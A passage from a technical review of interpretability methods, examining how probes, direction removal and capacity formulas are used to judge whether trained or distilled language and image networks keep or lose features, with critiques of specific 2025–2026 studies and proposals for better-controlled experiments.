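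The changes in the model's behaviour and in its representations seem to have different causes. If training pushes a weight steadily in one direction, the weight moves about ηt in t steps, where η is the learning rate. If the pushes are random, they partly cancel, and the distance grows only as η√t. The time needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for steady pushes and 1/η² for random ones. Cutting the learning rate to a third makes the move take three times as long if the pushes are steady and nine times as long if they are random. Luo and colleagues found the 1/η pattern for the model's behaviour and the 1/η² pattern for its representations.

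They also changed the training loss so that it no longer lowered the probability of tokens that were already very improbable. The representations decayed on the same schedule as before, which supports the idea that accumulated noise caused the decay. A strong enough pull towards the original weights prevented the decay, although the model still stopped using the deleted rules.

Luo and colleagues' linear probe also lost accuracy late in training, but they had refitted it only on texts that used the remaining rules, then tested it on texts containing a deleted one. It could therefore have failed just because the representations of the deleted rules had moved. The model's own predictions are better evidence of loss. They got worse at about the same time, so the model could no longer interpret the deleted rules properly.

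In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues trained a model on real English and French text, then continued with English only. The model stopped writing French well before 100 steps. They also compared its representations of French sentences with those of the same sentences with the words shuffled. The two became much more alike only after about 100 steps, which suggests that the model was then losing what it had learned about coherent French. The model recovered French immediately if French returned to the training data before that point, but relearned it much less readily if French returned later.

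A probe for whether text is French might have missed this loss. French text is still French when its words are shuffled, so a probe that detects a few common words could have stayed accurate while the model lost the rest of the language.

### A feature that training left out

*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) combines several tests to provide stronger evidence that a feature is missing from a representation. The inputs are sequences of 12-by-12-pixel images. A patch in one corner takes one of two values, chosen independently at each step with equal probability, while the background changes in a regular way. An agent needs to know the patch's value to earn a reward. But because the value can't be predicted, keeping it doesn't help an encoder that learns only by predicting its own representation of the next image.

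Pendharkar trained the same encoder with different objectives and then tested for the patch's value. A representation can hold at most one bit of information about that value.

| Training objective | Linear probe accuracy | Estimated information |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next representation | 51% | 0 bits |
| Predict the next representation and the reward | 100% | 1 bit |
| Reconstruct the image | 100% | 1 bit |

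The encoder can represent the patch, and a linear probe can read it when it is there. The information estimate comes from a small nonlinear network trained separately from the probe, so the result doesn't depend on a linear boundary. The estimate is only a lower bound, however, and both tests could miss a feature encoded in a sufficiently complicated way.

Pendharkar also checked that the representation hadn't collapsed, which would have destroyed every feature, including the patch. The check used the effective rank, which measures how evenly the representation's variation is spread over different directions. Variation spread equally over exactly 40 directions gives an effective rank of 40. The encoders that had dropped the patch had effective ranks between 38 and 42, so they still represented a lot about the images.

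Two further experiments suggest that the training objective was the cause. Widening the representation from 16 to 1,024 coordinates raised the probe's accuracy only from 51% to 56%, so a lack of space did not explain the low accuracy. In a second set of images, Pendharkar made the patch keep the same value from one step to the next. Encoding the value then helped with prediction, and the probe scored 100%, compared with 61% when the value was random.

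The encoder never learned to represent the patch, so this isn't forgetting. The loss is relative to the input and to what the same encoder keeps when trained on other objectives. The images are also very simple, and Pendharkar doesn't claim that large pretrained models drop features in this way.

In a third set of images, the linear probe scored 52% on an encoder that also learned to infer the agent's actions, but the separate information estimate averaged 0.16 bits, with large differences between runs. Some information about the patch had apparently survived in a form that the linear probe couldn't decode.

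### Removing a feature to see whether the network uses it

To test whether a network still uses a feature that a probe can read, researchers remove the feature and watch the network's behaviour. In the simplest version, they fit a probe, scale its weights to a vector w of length 1, and subtract the part of each representation that lies along w:

h′ = h − (h·w)w

They then run the rest of the network from h′. If the network does much worse at its task, they conclude that it needed the feature, and if its performance doesn't change, they conclude that it didn't.

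*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that subtracting one direction usually leaves the feature in place, so neither conclusion follows. Jiang trained small networks of several designs, all of width 128, on three tasks: determining whether the number of ones so far is even or odd (parity), combining a series of permutations, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. After removing the probe's direction, Jiang fitted a new probe to what was left. On one parity network, the original probe's accuracy was 98.7% and the new probe's was 98.8%. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within two percentage points of the original's.

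Suppose a network stores a feature y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe happens to read only the first coordinate. Removing that direction leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read the second coordinate perfectly. If the later layers use the first coordinate, the network fails at its task, and if they use the second, nothing changes. In both cases the feature is still there, so the experiment hasn't tested whether the network can do without it. (A probe that weighted the two coordinates equally would have removed both copies, so the result also depends on which probe the fitting finds.)

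Jiang therefore repeated the removal:

1. Fit a probe and remove its direction.
2. Fit a new probe to what is left and remove its direction too.
3. Continue until no new probe does better than guessing, or until 100 directions are gone.
4. Run the network without all of these directions and measure its accuracy on the task.
5. Remove the same number of random directions instead, and compare.

The last step matters because removing many directions can damage a network no matter what those directions encode. The losses in the table are shares of the network's accuracy above chance.

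| Task and network | Directions removed | New probe (chance) | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 51.7% (50%) | 97% | 0% |
| Permutations, Mamba-2 | 77 | 18.4% (16.7%) | 98% | 2% |
| Brackets, transformer | 100 | 31.4% (9.1%) | 93% | 59% |

Removing the features properly shows that networks on the first two tasks used them. Removing only one direction didn't make this clear, because the networks lost at most 4.9%. The bracket result is harder to interpret, because 100 directions are most of a representation of width 128, and removing that many random directions also does a lot of damage. The contrast is clearer at 32 directions, where the transformer lost 83% after the probe directions were removed and 4% after random ones were.

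In one parity network, however, a new linear probe scored 51.4%, barely above chance, after Jiang removed 23 directions from the last layer, but the network solved the task as well as before. The network computes its answers from this layer, so what remained must still have contained the parity in a form that linear probes couldn't read. A probe score near chance normally suggests that a feature is gone, and Pendharkar's separate information estimate guards against drawing that conclusion wrongly.

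Jiang also tested two pretrained language models of width 768, after fine-tuning them on parity. Removing 256 probe directions reduced Pythia-160M's accuracy above chance by 71% and Mamba-130M's by 89%, compared with less than 3% for random directions. But new probes fell to chance in only 4 of the 16 runs on pretrained models, so removing the features completely might have lowered accuracy further. Jiang attributes this to wider representations storing the same feature more redundantly. Removing the same number of directions may therefore leave more of the feature in a wide network than in a narrow one, and only a new probe trained on each network after the removal can show how much is left.

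## Do narrow students lose features that wide students keep?

Sarkar and Deka argue that their student of width 128 has permanently lost 88% of the teacher's features. They calculated this figure from a formula for how many features fit into a given width, and did not observe the loss of any particular feature. When they probed the student for six properties of texts, such as whether a text is in French, the average accuracy was the same as for the teacher.

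### The capacity formula

Suppose that each feature is inactive on a share α of tokens. By the formula, a representation of width d can hold at most d × g(α) features, where

g(α) = 1 / [(1 − α) ln(1/(1 − α))]

To estimate α, Sarkar and Deka trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 units on layer 12 of the teacher. They counted 28,665 units that were active often enough to be features, and on average 218 of these were active at once. A typical feature is therefore active on 218/28,665 = 0.76% of tokens, and

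g(α) = 1 / (0.0076 × ln 131) ≈ 27

A width of 128 has room for about 3,446 of the 28,665 features, which leaves out 88% of them. A width of 1,065 would fit them all.

Three assumptions turn this into a claim about distillation. The teacher's features are sparse, the student keeps the most important ones and drops the rest, and the hidden layer is the main bottleneck, so later layers can't make up for what it dropped. The student's loss then can't fall below

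L*(d) = Σ Iᵢ · E[xᵢ²], summed over the features that don't fit

where Iᵢ is a feature's importance and E[xᵢ²] is its average squared activation.

The formula rearranges an estimate from compressed sensing, which implies that m features need a width of k ln(m/k) when k of them are active. Our earlier estimate for a sparse decoder was twice as large, 2k ln(m/k). With the factor of 2, a width of 128 would hold only about 1,700 features, and the teacher would have room for fewer than half of the features that the autoencoder found in it. Even without the factor, the teacher would be too narrow to hold 1,097 of them. So either the formula isn't a strict limit, or the number of autoencoder units is a poor estimate of the number of features.

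The required width also depends heavily on how many units are active. For layer 8, the paper's table gives an average of 235 active units, which leads to a required width of 1,147, but its text gives about 7,400, which leads to a width of about 10,600.

How many features fit also depends on how we read them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that if every feature must have its own linear probe that works for any combination of k active features, the width must grow almost as fast as k², instead of k as for a sparse decoder. The paper also proves that adding a threshold to the probes barely helps. With 28,665 features, the proof covers only about a dozen active at once, so it gives no number for Pythia. Sarkar and Deka calculate capacity for a sparse decoder but test it with linear probes, so a probe could fail on a feature that fits by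 their formula.

The paper first checks the formula on small artificial autoencoders with 10, 20 or 40 known features and widths of up to 10. Over 140 cases, the predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.93. By our count, 140 is exactly the number of cases in which the formula predicts any loss. Only four of them, all with students of width 1, have α = 0.99, the sparsity closest to Pythia's 0.992. In the other 74 cases with that sparsity, the formula predicts no loss. The check is therefore weak evidence about large, very sparse networks. The formula also fails for features that are often active. It never gives fewer than 2.7 features per dimension, and at α = 0 it divides by zero, although the paper gives g = 1 there.

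### The loss floors

Sarkar and Deka then trained students of five widths for 30,000 steps, on about 490 million tokens each. They measured the loss as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's and the student's next-token probabilities, after flattening both somewhat. The loss is zero if these probabilities always match. To get the predicted values in the last column, they multiplied the formula's values by 8.97, a factor they fitted to these same losses.

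| Width | Parameters | Features that fit, by the formula | Loss (nats per token) | Excess over width 1,024 | Predicted excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18 million | 3,446 | 1.320 | 0.734 | 0.713 |
| 256 | 45 million | 6,892 | 1.008 | 0.422 | 0.359 |
| 512 | 127 million | 13,784 | 0.733 | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| 768 | 247 million | 20,676 | 0.652 | 0.066 | 0.014 |
| 1,024 | 405 million | 27,568 | 0.586 | 0 | 0.001 |

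Narrower students imitate the teacher less well. Sarkar and Deka attribute 0.586 of their loss to a baseline that no increase in width could remove, and the rest to features that don't fit. But the student of width 1,024 has the same shape as the teacher, so its loss would be zero if it copied the teacher's weights. The 0.586 must therefore come from the training, which was probably too short, and some of the narrower students' remaining loss may have the same cause.

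The losses had levelled off by the end of training, which Sarkar and Deka take as a sign that the students had reached a floor. But the learning rate was falling towards zero, which flattens a loss curve whether or not the network could still improve. Training the width-128 student for another 10,000 steps lowered its loss by 2.8%. A second student of that width, trained from a different random start, ended within 0.24% of the first. The result is repeatable, but both students could have stopped equally far from the best possible loss.

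Two different curves fit the five losses almost perfectly. One is the formula plus a constant baseline, with an R² of 0.993. The other is a simple power law, also from the paper, with an R² of 0.998:

loss = 11.6 × d^(−0.47) + 0.13

The two curves give different values for wider students. At a width of 4,096, the first gives about 0.6 and the second about 0.36, so the good fit is weak evidence for the formula.

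The students in the table also differ in parameter count, and the narrowest has about 23 times fewer parameters than the widest. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit prove that, for a broad class of problems, computing many features takes a minimum number of parameters as well as neurons, which limits how much distillation can shrink a network. A narrow student might have room to store a feature but too few parameters to compute it. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) reports a similar experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama teacher and students 1,024 to 3,072 wide. The students' average score on nine tests reached the teacher's at a width of about 2,048, but their score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, caught up only near the teacher's full width. The paper calls this result merely suggestive, because widening a student increases several kinds of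 capacity at once.

### Six concepts that survived

If the student of width 128 had lost most of the teacher's features, we might expect probes to notice. Sarkar and Deka chose six properties of texts, with 2,000 positive and 2,000 negative examples of each, and tested them all in the way we described for French. These are the accuracies on 800 held-out texts:

| Property | Teacher | Student, width 128 | Student, width 768 | Student, width 1,024 |
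|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a question | 74.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 77.1 |
| Is French | 99.4 | 98.9 | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| Contains code | 84.0 | 86.9 | 83.6 | 83.8 |
| Is about sports | 96.5 | 94.1 | 97.2 | 97.2 |
| Is a legal text | 97.8 | 97.4 | 97.8 | 97.2 |
| Is a medical text | 97.6 | 97.1 | 97.5 | 97.4 |

Average probe accuracy is 91.6% for both the teacher and the narrowest student. Hundreds of the autoencoder's features relate to a broad category such as French text, and Sarkar and Deka think enough of these survive in the narrow student for a probe to recognise the category. The student's higher loss would come from losing thousands of finer features, each of which matters very little.

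This may be right, but the probes can't confirm it. By this argument, the broad categories would still be readable whether the student had lost 88% of the features or none. The scores are about equally likely either way, so they are little evidence for or against the formula. Sarkar and Deka acknowledge that they used only coarse probes and that someone still needs to check individual features.

They suggest that the student of width 128 may have reallocated its limited capacity from sports to code, because its two largest changes are a rise of 2.9 points for code and a fall of 2.4 for sports. If the probes' errors are independent, the rise is 1.6 times its standard error and the fall is 2.3 times. Chance alone would produce a fall that large about 2% of the time for a single property, but about 13% of the time for at least one of six. The largest change in the table, 3.1 points for questions,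 is between the teacher and the student of the same width, so a lack of space can't be the reason for it.

The rise for code has a simpler explanation. A probe on the narrow student has fewer weights to estimate from the same 3,200 training texts. By our earlier formula for probes based on class averages, a feature that gives 86.9% accuracy at width 128 would give about 84.6% at width 1,024. The teacher's probe scored 84.0%, and the two wider students' probes scored about the same, as we would expect if width were the cause.

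For sports, the same correction makes the gap larger. An equally strong feature would score about 93.1% at width 1,024, and the teacher's probe scored 96.5%. This is the most likely real difference in the table. The teacher's probe got about 28 texts wrong and the student's about 47. If both were tested on the same texts, the result of a paired test would depend on how many errors they shared, which the paper doesn't report. With 14 shared errors, McNemar's test would give χ² = 7.7, which is still significant after allowing for six properties. With none, it would give 4.8, which isn't.

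The other four properties show no clear drop, but the test was too small to rule one out. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 97.5% to 96.5% with a power of 0.8 requires about 4,600 test texts if the two probes' errors are independent, or about 800 if the student's errors include all of the teacher's.

High scores are ambiguous as well, because an untrained student might also get them. Even random weights can preserve a text's words well, and French and code both have distinctive words. The paper, including its appendix, reports no probes on untrained students, no control tasks and no error bars for the probes. It used a second student only to compare losses. Without probing an untrained student of width 128, we can't tell how much of the 98.9% score for French depends on what the student learned from the teacher.

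### Do features disappear or overlap more?

The formula assumes that a student drops whole features and keeps the others intact. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained small artificial networks to store many features in few dimensions. Under what they call weak superposition, a network represents the most frequent features cleanly and ignores the rest, much as Sarkar and Deka assume. Under strong superposition, it instead represents all the features, and they overlap more as the width falls. Liu and colleagues could turn one kind of network into the other by changing the weight decay.

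They then examined four families of language models, including Pythia, and concluded that the models are in strong superposition. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and looked at the vectors the models use to score the next token. The average squared overlap between these vectors was roughly proportional to 1/d. The part of the loss that depends on model size was also roughly proportional to 1/d, with a measured exponent of 0.91. These results match the theory of strong superposition, in which overlap causes the loss.

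The evidence concerns tokens in the last step of the network, and features in a middle layer may behave differently. Sarkar and Deka's losses also fit this theory poorly, because their power law has an exponent of 0.47, about half the predicted value. Still, if Liu and colleagues are right about Pythia, it is misleading to say that 88% of the features are gone from a narrow student.

The two accounts imply different accuracies for individual probes. Suppose, as in our earlier model, that features have random directions and equal strength, and that 218 are active at once. If the student keeps all the features and only their overlap grows, every probe's accuracy falls from about 86% at width 1,024 to about 65% at width 128. If the student instead keeps 3,446 features and drops the other 25,219, probes at width 128 should do well on the kept features and no better than guessing on the dropped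 ones. Real features differ in strength and frequency, so neither pattern would be this neat.

### Students that reorganise their features

Other distilled networks suggest that students often rearrange what they learn from the teacher. DistilGPT-2 has half as many layers as its teacher, GPT-2, but the same width of 768, so width can't explain its failures. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) tested both networks on two tasks that researchers have studied closely in GPT-2.

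In the first task, the network should continue a text such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 prefers the right name 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT-2 only 35.2%, which is worse than guessing. In the second, the network should continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. DistilGPT-2 does nearly as well as its teacher on this task, with 87.3% against 94.0%. In GPT-2, an attention head (a part of a layer that copies information between tokens) in layer 9 compares the years. DistilGPT-2 has no layer 9, but a head in its layer 4 has almost the same attention pattern, with a correlation of 0.945, so anyone who looked for the comparison only in the layer with the same number would have missed it.

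Because the two networks have the same width, Faumi and Sumanathilaka could also take sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and run them unchanged on the student's activations. They measured how closely each unit's activity in the student matched its activity in the teacher. At layer 5 of both networks, the average correlation was 0.086. When they compared layers at the same relative depth, it rose to about 0.53 in the middle and late layers. Most of the apparent loss at layer 5 thus came from the choice of layer. Some of the remaining loss may come from the autoencoders, which can fail on a changed network for the same reasons a frozen probe can.

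In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) found that DistilGPT-2 relies on fewer components than its teacher, GPT-2. They had both networks continue sequences of numbers and removed one attention head at a time. Removing the head that helps find the next number cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 35% in GPT-2 and by 78% in DistilGPT-2. The student also seems to have merged two of the teacher's later blocks into one. A probe could be equally accurate on both networks despite these differences.

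Haskins and Adams summarise the similarity of two networks in an alignment score, which was 0.92 out of 1 for the task with the names. We calculate from their figures that DistilGPT-2 on average preferred the wrong name in their test too. A student can therefore have parts that resemble the teacher's and still fail at the task.

Image networks provide better evidence about width. Tian, Xu and Li (2025), in *From Per-Image Low-Rank to Encoding Mismatch*, examined a teacher of width 384 that cuts each image into 196 patches and computes a representation for each patch. For 99% of images, 61 dimensions are enough to capture 95% of the squared length of an image's patch representations. But different images need different dimensions, so a single set that works for 99% of images has to contain 302 of the 384.

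A student half as wide can't reproduce all these vectors with one fixed linear map, and trying to may lower its accuracy. In *Distillation Dynamics*, Tian, Xu and Li (2025) trained such a student to match the teacher's outputs, and it classified 77.0% of test images correctly. When they also trained it to match the teacher's last layer, accuracy fell to between 76.5% and 76.8%. These differences are small, and the paper lists only one result for each setting. Widening the student had a larger effect. In the first of the two papers, a student that imitates the teacher's features improved from 74.9% to 78.2% accuracy when only its last block was widened. Widening also helped students trained without a teacher.

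This shows that a narrow student can't copy the teacher's vectors, but it may still have the teacher's features. Much of the variation in those vectors may be unrelated to the feature we care about, and the student can encode that feature in its own way. So matching the teacher's activations is a poor test of whether a student has a feature.

### A better comparison

To find out whether narrow students lose features, we should compare them mainly with wide students trained the same way. The teacher was trained differently from its students, so a gap between it and a narrow student could come from width, distillation, or both.

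One student per width isn't enough, because students of the same width will differ by chance. *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026) reports five runs, with standard errors, for each of its image networks. Suppose probe accuracy varies between students of the same width with a standard deviation of one point. With five students at each of two widths, the two average accuracies must then differ by more than about 1.5 points for the difference to be significant. Testing on more texts makes each student's score more precise but doesn't reduce the variation between students.

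Three further kinds of network would help to identify the cause of a gap:

- Untrained students of each width show how accurate a probe can be without any learning.
- A wide student that we stop early, when its loss is still 1.320, imitates the teacher as badly as the narrow one does. If its probes show the same drop, poor imitation is a better explanation than a lack of space.
- A wide student with a single narrow layer, which squeezes the representation to 128 coordinates and expands it again, has nearly as many parameters as other wide students. If it loses the same features as a student that is narrow throughout, the width itself is probably responsible.

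The last of these would also test the assumption that the hidden layer is the bottleneck, because all information about the text would have to pass through 128 numbers to reach the later layers.

All the probes should use the same training texts and the same balanced test texts, so that we can compare their errors text by text. We should probe every layer, because a feature may have moved to a different layer, as one did in DistilGPT-2, and choose the best layer on separate texts. Learning curves show whether a gap closes with more labels. Repeatedly projecting the wide students' representations to 128 random coordinates shows whether their lead depends on their probes having more weights to fit. A probe with a hidden layer can find a feature that has become nonlinear. Control labels tied to websites, with texts from every site in both the training and test sets, show how much each probe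 can memorise.

We should also probe some properties that we don't expect to depend on width, just as Tsatsos included labels unrelated to safety. If accuracy in narrow students falls by two points for nearly every label, including trivial ones such as whether a text begins with "How", we should look for a general cause before concluding that the students lost a particular feature.

### The teacher's own features as targets

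The six broad properties were too coarse to test the formula, but the teacher's sparse autoencoder offers thousands of finer targets. Sarkar and Deka propose such a test themselves. Since the teacher and the students split text into the same tokens, it could work like this:

1. Choose a few hundred of the autoencoder's features, from the most to the least important.
2. Run the same texts through the teacher and mark the tokens on which each feature is active.
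3. Train probes to predict these marks from the students' representations of the same tokens.
4. For each width, plot accuracy against the features' rank in importance.

The formula predicts that the feature ranked 10,000th should be missing at widths of 128 and 256, which have room for 3,446 and 6,892 features, and present at 512, which has room for 13,784. If features only overlap more in narrower students, accuracy should instead fall gradually as width decreases, with no sudden drop at a particular rank.

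This test has to compare narrow students with wide students, not with the teacher. A unit of the autoencoder is active exactly when a weighted sum of the teacher's coordinates exceeds a threshold, so a linear probe on the teacher can reach 100%. Even a second network just like the teacher, trained from a different random start, would probably score lower.

Less important features also tend to be rarer, because Sarkar and Deka define importance as the average squared activation. Probes for rare features have fewer positive examples, which could lower their accuracy at low ranks in every student. Each probe should therefore get the same number of positive examples. Finding 400 takes about 53,000 tokens for a feature of average frequency, but about 40 million for the rarest feature that Sarkar and Deka counted. The control task can assign a random label to each token type, since the same tokens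 recur in the training and test texts.

The autoencoder's units also may not be the teacher's real features. Shi and colleagues point out that an autoencoder can split one feature into several units. They also cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. We could train two autoencoders from different starts and use only the features that appear in both. We could also repeat the test with random directions. If narrow students predict activity along random directions of the teacher's representation just as badly, their failure isn't specific to meaningful features.

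Using a single dictionary for both networks would avoid defining features by the teacher alone. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses one, called a crosscoder, to study students that learn from the teacher's feedback on their own answers. It found that this training gave the students no new features and only changed how strongly they used the features they already shared with the teacher. Sarkar and Deka's students differ because they had to learn all their features during distillation.

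### Accuracy and selectivity can point in opposite directions

Suppose we probe a wide and a narrow student for French, using the control labels for websites, and get these invented results:

| | Wide student | Narrow student |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for French | 95% | 93% |
| Accuracy on the control task | 70% | 55% |
| Selectivity | 25 points | 38 points |

The narrow student is two points worse than the wide student on accuracy but 13 points better on selectivity. To see how much the two students could differ, we can work out how much memorising might contribute.

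The control task has two labels, so guessing scores 50%. A probe that has memorised a share m of the websites and guesses on the rest scores m + (1 − m)/2. By this formula, the wide student's probe, which scores 70%, has memorised 40% of the websites, and the narrow student's probe, which scores 55%, has memorised 10%.

Now assume that the probes memorise just as many sites in the real task, and that each site is either entirely French or not French at all. The probe is then always right about a memorised site. For other sites, it has to rely on the feature and is right with some probability a. Its accuracy is m + (1 − m)a, so

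- wide student: 0.40 + 0.60a = 0.95, which gives a = 91.7%
- narrow student: 0.10 + 0.90a = 0.93, which gives a = 92.2%

On this assumption, French is as easy to read from the narrow student as from the wide one, and the two-point drop comes entirely from memorising fewer sites.

But the probes may not memorise anything in the real task. A probe can fit random labels only by memorising them, whereas French has a general pattern that is easier to learn than a list of sites. In that case, the feature alone accounts for the 95% and the 93%, and the narrow student's representation really is harder to read. The four numbers fit both cases, so the narrow student's higher selectivity doesn't favour either.

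A new test set from websites that don't appear in the training data would distinguish the two cases. Memorised sites wouldn't help there, so the probes should score about 92% on both students in the first case, and 95% and 93% in the second. The test set would have to be large. With 800 texts, 95% and 93% would mean 40 and 56 errors. If the probes had no errors in common, McNemar's test would give χ² = 2.7, which isn't significant.

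If the gap persists on new websites, how we interpret it depends on how well probes do on untrained students. Suppose that probes score 91% on untrained wide students and 86% on untrained narrow ones. Training has then added four points to the wide student's score and seven to the narrow one's, and the narrow student may score lower only because it computes fewer random functions of the text. If untrained students of both widths score 80%, training has added 15 points to the wide student's score and 13 to the narrow one's. We could then reasonably suspect that the narrow student learned less about French, provided that the gap recurs in other students of the same widths and doesn't close as we add labelled texts.
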